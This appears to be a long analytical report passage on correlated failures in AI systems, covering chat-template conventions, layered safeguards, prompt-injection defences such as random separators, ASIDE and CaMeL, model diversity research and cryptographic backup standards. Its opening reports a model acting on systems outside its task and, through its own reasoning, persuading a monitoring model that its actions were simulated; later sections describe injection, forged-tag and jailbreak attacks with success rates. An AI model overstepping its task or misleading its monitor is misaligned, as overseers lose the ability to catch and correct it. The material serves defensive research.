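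The September assessment did not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but Anthropic regrets leaving out some training tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish. It left them out partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. A version trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Biased reasoning therefore seems to depend partly on what a vendor trains its models to do when they get stuck.

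A model's biased reasoning can also make the safeguard that monitors it fail. Anthropic gave the record of the Mythos 5 incident to a monitor based on Opus 4.8, which flagged only about 1% of the actions because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded it that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions, the monitor flagged about half. Both models come from Anthropic, and the experiment doesn't show whether another vendor's monitor would have been harder to persuade.

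### What part the chat conventions played

The fault in Irregular's tests was in the test environment, which is separate from the role tags, the role scheme, the training recipe and the software that builds the prompt. Comparing the four vendors' models on those layers alone would not have revealed it. Nobody forged a role tag, and there is no sign that the models confused one speaker with another. A model with an entirely different chat template could have used the same open connection.

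The role scheme may still have influenced what the models did next. The false statement about internet access came from the people running the test, whom a model has good reason to believe. A role scheme only determines whose instructions take priority, but a model may also treat it as a guide to whose factual claims are correct. Anthropic now asks testers to tell models not to use the internet, instead of telling them they have no access. That instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

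Instructions may also become less effective as a conversation adds turns after them. Researchers inserted a user message into the Mythos 5 record, reminding the model to leave alone any system not named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 55% when one of its own turns came in between, and 40% when three did. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents.

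An agent's conversation can contain hundreds of its own messages and tool results after the last human message. If other vendors' models also give less weight to an instruction the further back it is, they share a weakness that comes from their common conversation format and matters most in long tasks. The evidence so far comes only from Claude models, and it covers how long a model keeps going after reaching a real system, not how it reached that system.

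## Using different systems as a defence

Companies can try to limit joint failures by using systems that differ. They can buy models from several vendors, make the markers around untrusted text unpredictable, or choose a model built to separate instructions from data. The benefit depends on what the systems still have in common and how the company combines them, so adding the same model can make one application safer and another more dangerous.

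### How the combination changes the risk

Suppose a bank has three systems that each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another. If all three must approve a payment, a fraudulent payment gets through only when all three fail, which happens 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. If each system can send payments by itself, a fraudulent payment can get through when at least one fails, which happens 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of the time. The bank would then be safer with a single system, which fails only 10% of the time.

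Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures come from a cause that affects all three. If p is the failure rate of each system, β is the share of its failures that have the common cause, and n is the number of systems, then

P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term is the risk of failure from a common cause, and the second is the risk that all the systems fail by coincidence. With three systems, the total is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.1%, more than ten times the risk if failures were independent. Adding a fourth system lowers it only to 1.0%, whereas with independent failures it would cut the risk from 0.1% to 0.01%. Halving β would help much more, lowering the risk to about 0.6% with just three systems.

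| When harm occurs | Independent failures | A tenth of failures have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| All three systems fail | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| At least two fail | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| Any one fails | 27.1% | 25.6% |

The common cause does the most damage when the bank needs at least one system to work. It makes little difference to a majority vote at these failure rates, and it helps slightly when any failure is harmful.

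Many real applications combine these arrangements. An attack on a chat model with several safeguards has to get past all of them, but a harmless request fails if any one of them objects. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured both effects. If two safeguards let through shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

P(both let an attack through) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

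Two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if they were independent, but 5.5% if the correlation were 0.5.

The researchers put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and let an automated attack adapt to each of them. Repeated runs of the attack on the unprotected model succeeded on much the same harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that. Much of the overlap between the safeguards' failures therefore comes from some requests being easier to get answered than others. The safeguards may still share weaknesses that the experiment was too imprecise to detect.

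Only one of the seven safeguards, a separate model that classifies requests and replies, made a large difference. It cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six had no clear effect. A different kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past this classifier 19% of the time. Together, the seven safeguards refused 83% of harmless test requests, more than the 60% predicted from measuring each one separately. Adding safeguards because they look different can therefore make a system much less useful while providing little protection.

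### Choosing models that make different mistakes

To lower β, a company needs models that differ in a way that affects their failures. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to find such models by measuring how differently they write. They collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran the answers through a compression program. Such a program shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, so two answers with similar patterns take up less space together than separately. If C(x) is the compressed length of answer x, and xy is the two answers joined together, then

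distance(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

For example, if two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 600 bytes together, the distance is (600 − 400)/500 = 0.4. If they had no patterns in common, they would compress to about 900 bytes together, and the distance would be about 1. The distance also depends on each answer's length and mix of characters, so the researchers repeated the calculation with each answer's bytes shuffled and kept only the part of the distance that the shuffled versions did not predict.

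The researchers then checked how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy and for differences in what the answers meant. The partial correlation, which holds those two factors fixed, averaged −0.216 across the benchmarks, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. It was negative on all ten but clearly negative on only four. With two stronger models for measuring meaning, the average weakened to −0.128 and −0.106.

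The relationship is weak. A correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in shared wrong answers that remains after the adjustments. Tieman and Markou suggest that this is partly because the models were all rather alike, which left little diversity to measure.

Even so, the measure helped the researchers choose better groups. From the 501,942 possible groups of five among the 38 models, they took the 200 that were most varied by this measure. When these groups decided by majority vote, they gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from other groups of similar accuracy. They also gave slightly more correct answers. When four of the five models had to agree, the varied groups mostly just left more questions unanswered.

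With accuracy held fixed, models whose answers differed in meaning shared about as many wrong answers as models whose answers were similar in meaning. A company that picks two models because they give contrasting opinions may therefore gain little protection against shared mistakes. Tieman and Markou tested only questions with a definite answer. They did not test models under attack, or agents that use tools or read each other's messages.

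### Training predictors that do not fail together

A developer could also try to train several models so that they make mistakes on different cases. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) work out how far this is possible when all the models learn from the same data. They study predictors that answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to approve a loan, and ask how to prevent cases where every lender wrongly rejects the same applicant.

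Let q be the chance that a newly trained predictor gets a particular applicant wrong. If k lenders train on k separate datasets, the chance that all of them get this applicant wrong is qᵏ. If they share one dataset, that chance depends on whether the errors come from unrepresentative data or from random choices during training, such as the starting values of the predictor's weights.

New random choices cannot make up for missing data. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group of people with unusual but good credit histories. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from this group, in which case all the lenders may reject the group's members, however many predictors they train. To bring that chance below 1%, they need a sample of about 4,600. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any training method needs an amount of data that grows at least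 in proportion to log(1/γ), where γ is the acceptable chance that all the predictors fail on the applicant.

The outlook is better if the errors come from random choices. The researchers consider replicable training methods, which usually make the same prediction from different samples of data if the random choices are the same. Such a method sounds like a recipe for uniformity. But since its predictions hardly depend on the sample, its errors come mainly from the random choices, and each predictor with new random choices gets a fresh chance to be right. Let ρ be the chance that predictions from two samples differ. If q is below one half, then for a share of at least 1 − √ρ of samples,

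P(all k predictors are wrong) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and five predictors, the formula guarantees a joint failure rate of at most 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, on at least 90% of samples. The actual rate may be lower. For five independent predictors, the rate would be 0.001%.

Replicable training also needs a great deal of data. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to give each predictor its own part of the data, unless the developer needs replicability for another reason. Each predictor may then be less accurate than one trained on all the data, but the predictors' errors are more independent.

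Many AI products start from the same base model, which also makes their failures dependent. Suppose half of all possible base models lead to products that get a certain input wrong 20% of the time, and the other half lead to products that never do. A product built on a randomly chosen base model then fails on this input 10% of the time. Three products built on independently chosen base models all fail with probability 0.1³ = 0.1%, but three products that share one randomly chosen base model all fail with probability 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.4%.

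These results are about yes-or-no predictors, and a chat model can go wrong in many more ways. The guarantee also applies to each input separately, for most samples of data. An attacker who searches for an input after training may find one of the exceptions.

### Models from several vendors

Buying from several vendors is the simplest way for a company to diversify its AI systems, because it requires no access to the models' internals. The models differ in their training and usually in their role tags, so some of their failures should be separate. But Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, warns against treating the vendor's name as proof of independence. Changing vendors changes the training procedure and often the earlier models from which the new one derives, but the new model has probably learned from much of the same public data, and the company may run it with the same prompts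 and tools.

Ghanem proposes a direct test for a company that uses one model to write software and another to check it. The company compares how often the checker misses the writer's mistakes with how often it misses mistakes planted independently. If it misses 30% of the writer's mistakes and 10% of the planted ones, the two models share blind spots, even if they come from different vendors.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the benefit of mixing models. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems, then combined the solutions by voting in groups of three or five. Groups that mixed models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with only 24% to 27% for groups from a single model. Asking the same model in a different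 way hardly helped.

The absolute improvement was small. Single solutions were fully correct 88% of the time, compared with 91% for mixed groups of five. Groups of five from one model did better, at 94%, probably because strong models produced more of the solutions that passed the entry test. Mixing models is therefore not worthwhile if a company has to add weak ones to do it.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with AI agents in place of students. Agents running models from several vendors produced 48 usable programs in three programming languages. Of these, 27 never failed in a million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake. They had to find the smallest circle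 containing three points, but used the circle through all three, which is sometimes larger.

Majority votes in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The gain is less impressive than it looks because one program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the original average. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures. Voting was very good at overruling that one program, but less good at overruling a mistake that many programs shared. The experiment covered only one problem, and *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) finds that the gains depend strongly on the specification, the programming language and how the programs are generated.

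A second vendor may be more useful when one model checks another. In the agent teams that *PlanFlip* (2026) attacks, one injected instruction can mislead both the planner and a critic that runs on the same model. Defences that mixed underlying models did better than those that used a single model in 15 of 16 comparisons.

Different models can still fail together if they rely on the same information. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), researchers added a false headline to the news that trading agents read. It changed the decisions of all four models tested, from three vendors, in 46% to 72% of trials. A plausible headline can mislead any model that relies on the news, so a trader probably needs a second source of news more than a second model. The researchers suggest comparing separate news feeds but did not test this.

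A check that does not use a language model can add a different kind of variety. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a fixed filter on the model's output prevented every leak of a secret in 15,000 attacks, whereas none of the models could reliably protect a secret by itself. Such a filter suits cases where somebody can write down exactly what must not get out. It would be much harder to write one that recognises every piece of bad advice. Short tests can also make a defence look better than it is. In the same experiments, one defence that relied on the model had a leak rate of 0.4% over 25 rounds of attack and 3.8% over 277.

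Using several vendors costs more and exposes the customer's data to more companies. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* adds that a company may have to accept less consistency and efficiency, and advises it to be suspicious when all its agents agree in an ambiguous or unfamiliar situation. An attacker who knows which models the company uses can test attacks on each of them and send only one that defeats them all. If any of the models can act alone, the attacker needs to defeat only the weakest.

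### Unpredictable markers

Random markers apply the idea behind address randomisation to conversations. An attacker who cannot predict a marker cannot copy it exactly. Models often do worse with unfamiliar role tags, so a vendor would probably have to train its model to handle tags that change with every conversation. Most methods that researchers have tested leave the role tags alone and put extra separators around untrusted text, with an instruction that explains them.

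Among the earlier versions, *FATH* (2024) used tags made from a hash, a code that is hard to forge. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) picked a pair of separators at random for each request from a fixed set of 84 pairs. The set is public, so an attacker can look up the pairs, and a leaked pair may work again later.

In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) generate a new pair of separators for every request instead of using a fixed set. Each separator contains a random-looking code with 2⁹⁶ possible values, which makes it practically impossible to guess. Compared with the fixed set, the new method cut the success rate of an attack combining disguised spelling with urgent language from 88% to 38% on Llama-3.3-70B. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate fell only from 45% to 38%, which could be chance. The success rate of another attack,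 which split its instructions into parts, fell from 87% to 13% on Llama, though with only 30 trials for each method.

The method adds at most a few thousandths of a second to a request, and a model that graded 100 harmless answers rated them no worse than before.

It is less clear that unpredictability produced the gain. The attack texts were written in advance, and no separators leaked in the trials of the disguised-spelling attack, so the attacker was not exploiting a known separator even with the fixed set. The new separators also look different from the old ones, and Llama may have recognised them more easily as boundaries. A fairer test would compare separators of the same form, some fixed and some new each time, against an attacker who tries to learn them.

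Such an attacker can still ask the model to repeat the separators. Llama did so every time, with both methods, but under the new method a leaked pair is useless for any other request. Someone who can read the application's logs might also be able to reconstruct a separator, so Dorzhiev and Liu recommend adding a secret key.

A more serious problem is that a model does not check markers as strictly as an ordinary program would. Rough copies of role tags often work, so an attacker may not need the exact code, and Ye and colleagues found that writing style can outweigh tags. Random markers are therefore most useful against ready-made attacks that rely on exact copies, including those prepared once and sent to many vendors' models.

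Markers around a tool's output also don't protect the boundaries inside it. The attacks in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) forge individual pieces of data, such as a button on a web page, so a model may correctly identify all of the text as tool output and still click the wrong button. Without defences, the attacks succeeded 31% to 43% of the time on structured data and 33% to 100% of the time on web pages, depending on the model.

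### Separating instructions from data inside the model

Markers are part of the text, so an attacker can imitate them. Some researchers instead change how the model represents each token, depending on where it came from. A model first turns every token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embeddings of data and leave those of instructions as they are. If e is the ordinary embedding of a token, the model receives

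e for an instruction, and Re for data, where RᵀR = I

The condition on R makes it a rotation, which changes an embedding's direction but not its length. The word "delete" therefore has one representation in a user's request and another on a web page. The rotation also preserves the angles between embeddings, so two words with similar meanings remain similar when both are data. The surrounding software applies the rotation, and nothing an attacker writes on the page can undo it.

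Zverev and colleagues tried this on a range of models. The models separated instructions from data much better, with no loss of performance, and resisted prompt injection better even without special safety training. The rotation adds no parameters, but the developer has to build it in and fine-tune the model with it, so customers of a closed model cannot add it themselves. The software must also label text correctly. If an application pastes a web page into the user's request, the model will treat the page as instructions.

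Other designs add a role label to every token's embedding, leave gaps in the position numbers between messages, or process each role in a separate stream. Edelman and colleagues note that these designs resisted prompt injection better in their developers' tests, but that those tests did not include forged special tokens. That omission matters because models do not rely on genuine markers alone, and they could neglect a new signal in the same way if their training rarely requires them to use it.

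Even a model that separates instructions from data perfectly has to use the data. The false headline in the trading experiment contained no instruction, so separation would not have stopped it. An attacker can also write something persuasive enough that the model acts on it without mistaking it for an instruction.

Separation could make joint failures rarer by making each model more reliable. In the bank's calculation, halving each system's failure rate to 5% cuts the chance that all three fail from 1.1% to 0.5%, even if a tenth of the failures still have a common cause. But separation does not make models from different vendors more varied, and if they all adopted one design, they would share its flaws.

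A company that cannot change the model can separate instructions from data in the software around it. CaMeL does this by keeping the user's instructions apart from whatever the tools return. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested it on teams of agents. Giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced successful prompt injections to nearly zero. The attacks that still worked all exploited messages between agents. Text from a tool lost its label when one agent passed it on, so the next agent treated it as a trusted instruction. A version that kept the labels across the whole team stopped every attack in the test.

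## What common standards gain and cost

Companies adopt common standards largely because using many different ones costs money and causes mistakes. With shared chat conventions, companies see the savings in everyday work. The added risk that systems will fail together is harder to see because it may come from an event that has not happened yet.

### What developers gain

Giving a model the wrong chat template causes what Hugging Face calls "severe, silent performance degradation". The typical loss is hard to estimate because the few measurements cover different kinds of mistake. Removing the markers altogether made Llama-3-8B much worse at exam questions, while the bug in K2-Horizon's tool formats lowered scores by only about two percentage points.

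Some mistakes barely change how a prompt looks to a person but may change how the model behaves. Raschka's *why prompt templates matter* describes software that writes out the conversation with its markers, then converts the text into tokens in a separate step. If both steps add the special token that opens the conversation, the model receives two of them. A stray space or line break also changes the tokens.

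Somebody has to keep every format working in every program that runs models. In *What is the correct chat template when serving gemma4?*, a forum thread about the program vLLM, a user reports that the template from vLLM's guide made Gemma 4 omit its reasoning when calling tools. Removing the template solved the problem, but the user could not tell whether the model needed it for something else. The volunteer repairs in *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* have reached version 22.3. Ten formats and six programs make 60 combinations to test, but one common format would leave only six. Birman and Schneider's argument for uniform desktops applies here too, since experts can check one setup much more carefully than many.

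A common format also helps when a provider fails. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) warn that a firm may face significant costs if a software glitch or ransomware attack forces it to change AI providers. They wrote for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system. A common message list spares the firm from rewriting its software, though the firm still has to test the new model.

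Researchers benefit similarly. The Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for testing models, has a single setting that applies each model's own template, so researchers can put the same questions to many models. This still takes some care, because the program normally puts a space between question and answer and has to leave it out when it uses a template.

Most of these gains come from the common message list, not from common role tags. The newsletter *Asimov's Addendum* observes that request formats have largely converged on OpenAI's and that tool descriptions are converging too, but that chat templates have made little progress toward a common format. People can still switch providers and run shared tests reasonably well because software adds each model's own tags. Common tags would mainly reduce upkeep and let more people examine the same format.

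That extra scrutiny could help a lot. Suppose ten vendors each have their own format, and each format has a 10% chance of containing a serious unnoticed flaw. On average one vendor is exposed, and there is almost no chance that all ten are. Now suppose they share one format, and closer examination cuts the chance of a flaw to 2%. The average falls to 0.2 vendors, but there is a 2% chance that all ten are exposed. A customer of one vendor should therefore prefer the common format, while a government that worries mainly about losing all ten at once should prefer separate ones.

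### When a better tool makes everyone worse off

In that example, the only downside of the common standard is a rare disaster. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared tool can also make ordinary decisions worse, even if it is more accurate than what it replaces.

In one model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own interviewers or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest person on its list who is still available.

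In a small example of what can go wrong, three people apply to two firms, and only one would be good at the job. Each firm's interviewers rank that person first 60% of the time and last otherwise, and their mistakes are independent of the other firm's. The algorithm ranks the good applicant first 80% of the time and last otherwise. The table shows the chance that a firm hires the good applicant.

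| The firm uses | Rival uses its own interviewers | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own interviewers | 42% | 36% |
| The algorithm | 56% | 40% |

If both firms rely on interviewers, at least one of them spots the good applicant 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²). Each firm is equally likely to benefit, so each has a 42% chance of hiring that applicant. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses first gets the good applicant 80% of the time. When the algorithm is wrong, both firms make the same mistake and neither hires the good applicant, so each firm's chance is 40%.

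A firm that keeps its interviewers while its rival uses the algorithm has a 60% chance of success when it chooses first. When it chooses second, it succeeds only if the algorithm was wrong and its own interviewers are right, which happens 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of the time. Its average chance of success is 36%.

A firm therefore does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. Both firms adopt it, and each gets 40% instead of 42%, because they lose the second opinion that sometimes picked out an applicant the first firm had overlooked. The total is highest, at 92%, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its interviewers, but neither firm wants to be the one using interviewers.

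If h is the interviewers' accuracy and a is the algorithm's, the firms in this example are trapped when

2h / (1 + h) < a < 1 − (1 − h)²

With h = 0.6, that means an accuracy between 75% and 84%. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own interviewers, and above it, both firms gain from adopting the algorithm. A shared tool is therefore most likely to do this kind of harm when it is only moderately better than the alternatives.

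Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version that needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, the top person on either list must still be better, on average, than the second person on that list. Second, the firm that picks later must do better when the firm that picks first ranks less accurately. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt, even though this leaves them worse off in total. The result resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everybody's journey slower.

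These conditions do not always hold. In the Plackett–Luce model, a standard model of ranking, the next person on a shared list is as good on average as the top choice from a fresh ranking, so sharing the algorithm does no harm. With 15 applicants and a certain pattern of random errors, a firm can do better with its rival's ranking than with an independent one of equal accuracy.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also small. With three firms and four applicants, each firm's average gain from hiring was about 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another example, the total fell by about 4%. They can construct cases where the total goes from positive to negative, but these depend on applicants who would cost a firm more than they produce. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related model of hiring.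 It concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model, but leaves the question open for others.

A small loss of this kind could last for years, because no crash or outage would draw attention to it and each firm would see only that the algorithm outperformed its interviewers.

### Whether this applies to chat formats

The theorem does not apply directly to chat formats, because they do not rank anything. Vendors could still fall into a similar trap under certain conditions.

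The common format would have to separate speakers somewhat better than the vendors' own formats, or no vendor would have a reason to adopt it. Different formats would have to fail on different inputs, so that one model could resist an attack that fooled another. Somebody would also have to benefit from that difference. In the hiring model somebody always does, because both firms choose from the same applicants. With chat models, a customer benefits when using one vendor's model to check another's, and a country benefits when it depends on some vendors' systems still working after others have failed. Vendors would also have to ignore this benefit when choosing a format.

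Suppose each vendor's own format lets through 10% of attacks, independently of the others, and a common format lets through 4%. A vendor whose customers consider only its own failure rate will choose the common format. But if the same attacks defeat both models once they share a format, a customer who is harmed only when two vendors' models both fail would see the risk rise from 1% to 4%.

The weak point in this argument is its assumption that the two separate formats fail independently. Open models' templates are public, so an attacker can imitate both formats in one message, and an attack that relies on writing style may not need to imitate either. If the two formats usually failed together, the customer's risk would be close to 10%, and the common format would be an improvement.

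The theorem applies much more closely to companies that choose the same model than to vendors that choose the same format. For example, employers who all rank CVs with one popular model are in nearly the same position as Kleinberg and Raghavan's two firms.

### A standard with a reserve

Cryptographers need common standards because two computers can exchange secrets only if both use the same method. The US standards agency, NIST, has tried to limit the danger of relying on one method by keeping a second in reserve.

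NIST's main method for general encryption is ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over a connection that others can observe. ML-KEM should resist quantum computers, which could break many older methods. Its security depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In 2025, NIST chose HQC as a backup. HQC relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices, which NIST said could be important if someone discovered a weakness in ML-KEM. The same weakness might also affect a backup based on lattices.

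NIST's standards for digital signatures also show that more methods don't always mean more variety, just as sixty lines of corn could share one cytoplasm. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, ML-DSA is the main recommendation, FN-DSA is for applications that need smaller signatures, and SLH-DSA is larger and slower but useful as a backup because it uses different mathematics. ML-DSA and FN-DSA both rely on lattices, so the three methods rest on only two kinds of mathematics.

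On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published several results about lattices that it had found with unreleased Claude models, including a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the work only slightly weakens the mathematics behind two encryption standards. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

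These results can support arguments both for and against keeping a reserve. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, calls the attack completely theoretical and finds it somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that AI companies are examining ML-KEM and ML-DSA closely and that this is the best attack they have found. Such scrutiny is a real advantage of a common standard, since a method that few people use would attract less of it. But the attack also shows that one new idea can apply to a whole family of methods at once. An improved version would probably not harm HQC, because HQC does not use lattices. The results are therefore a good reason to finish HQC as a reserve, though not to abandon ML-KEM.

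HQC was not ready when the results appeared. NIST had planned to release a draft standard about a year after choosing it and a final version in 2027. Valsorda notes that the National Security Agency allows only ML-KEM and ML-DSA for general use in the most sensitive US government systems. Unless the agency changes its rules, HQC will not be an option there even when it is finished.

Another warning that week showed how useful it is to have a replacement ready. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US officials announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptographic systems, although the officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency told operators of sensitive networks to move to quantum-resistant methods faster. Valsorda infers from the agency's wording that some of the most common older methods, which use elliptic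 curves, are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. If so, ML-KEM is itself the replacement, and it is available only because NIST began looking for one years before anyone urgently needed it. A short warning could also help a great many organisations, because they all use the same few methods.

NIST urges organisations to build systems that can quickly swap one encryption method for another. Vendors of chat models could similarly keep a backup format. But a model cannot quickly switch to a format it has never learned, so its vendor would have to train it on both formats in advance, as K2-Horizon's developers did with their tool formats.

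A second set of role tags would be a weak backup, because a model might confuse speakers in the same way whatever the tags look like. A design such as ASIDE, which marks data inside the model instead of in the text, is closer to HQC, a backup that uses different mathematics. Such a design would also need protection against attackers who try to make the software fall back on the weaker format.

### What official bodies mean by uniformity

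Cecchetti and colleagues list "model uniformity" as one of eleven existing features of AI that can threaten financial stability. They list the small number of AI providers as a separate feature, and find that each contributes to four of the five main sources of systemic risk. These sources include common exposures, where many institutions stand to lose from the same event, and a lack of substitutes for a service that fails. The count doesn't measure how large each feature's effect is.

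Uniformity here means that many institutions use the same model or data source, or different products built on a few underlying models. One flaw or corrupt data update could then make them all fail at once. Traditional stress tests would not capture this risk well because they look at how much banks owe one another. Even without a malfunction, if many banks' models react to bad news by recommending the same sales, prices fall further than they otherwise would.

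Cecchetti and colleagues point out that herding in risk management is older than AI. Risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and four companies hold more than half of the market for financial risk management systems. AI may make the herding worse.

British institutions are mainly concerned with the number of providers. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified dependence on a few suppliers of models and infrastructure as a possible systemic risk. A parliamentary committee heard evidence that British firms rely too heavily on a few providers. A firm cannot see how many others depend on the same model, and its own controls cannot remove the shared risk.

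Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote *International AI Safety Report 2026* with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Like the financial bodies, they warn that a fault in one popular model can spread to every application built on it. They add that apparently independent models may also share vulnerabilities, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways, which they call model convergence.

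The financial bodies warn about market concentration and institutions that react alike, while Bengio and colleagues warn about similarities in how models work internally. None of these warnings is about role tags or chat templates. Chat conventions could contribute to the internal similarities, but the warnings are not evidence that they do.

Regulators can keep too many firms from depending on one vendor by encouraging competition and making it easier to switch. That would do little about a weakness that every vendor's model has. It might even make vendors more alike, because a common format is one of the things that makes switching easy. Regulators could reduce this side effect by requiring vendors to accept a common message list while leaving each free to choose its own role tags.
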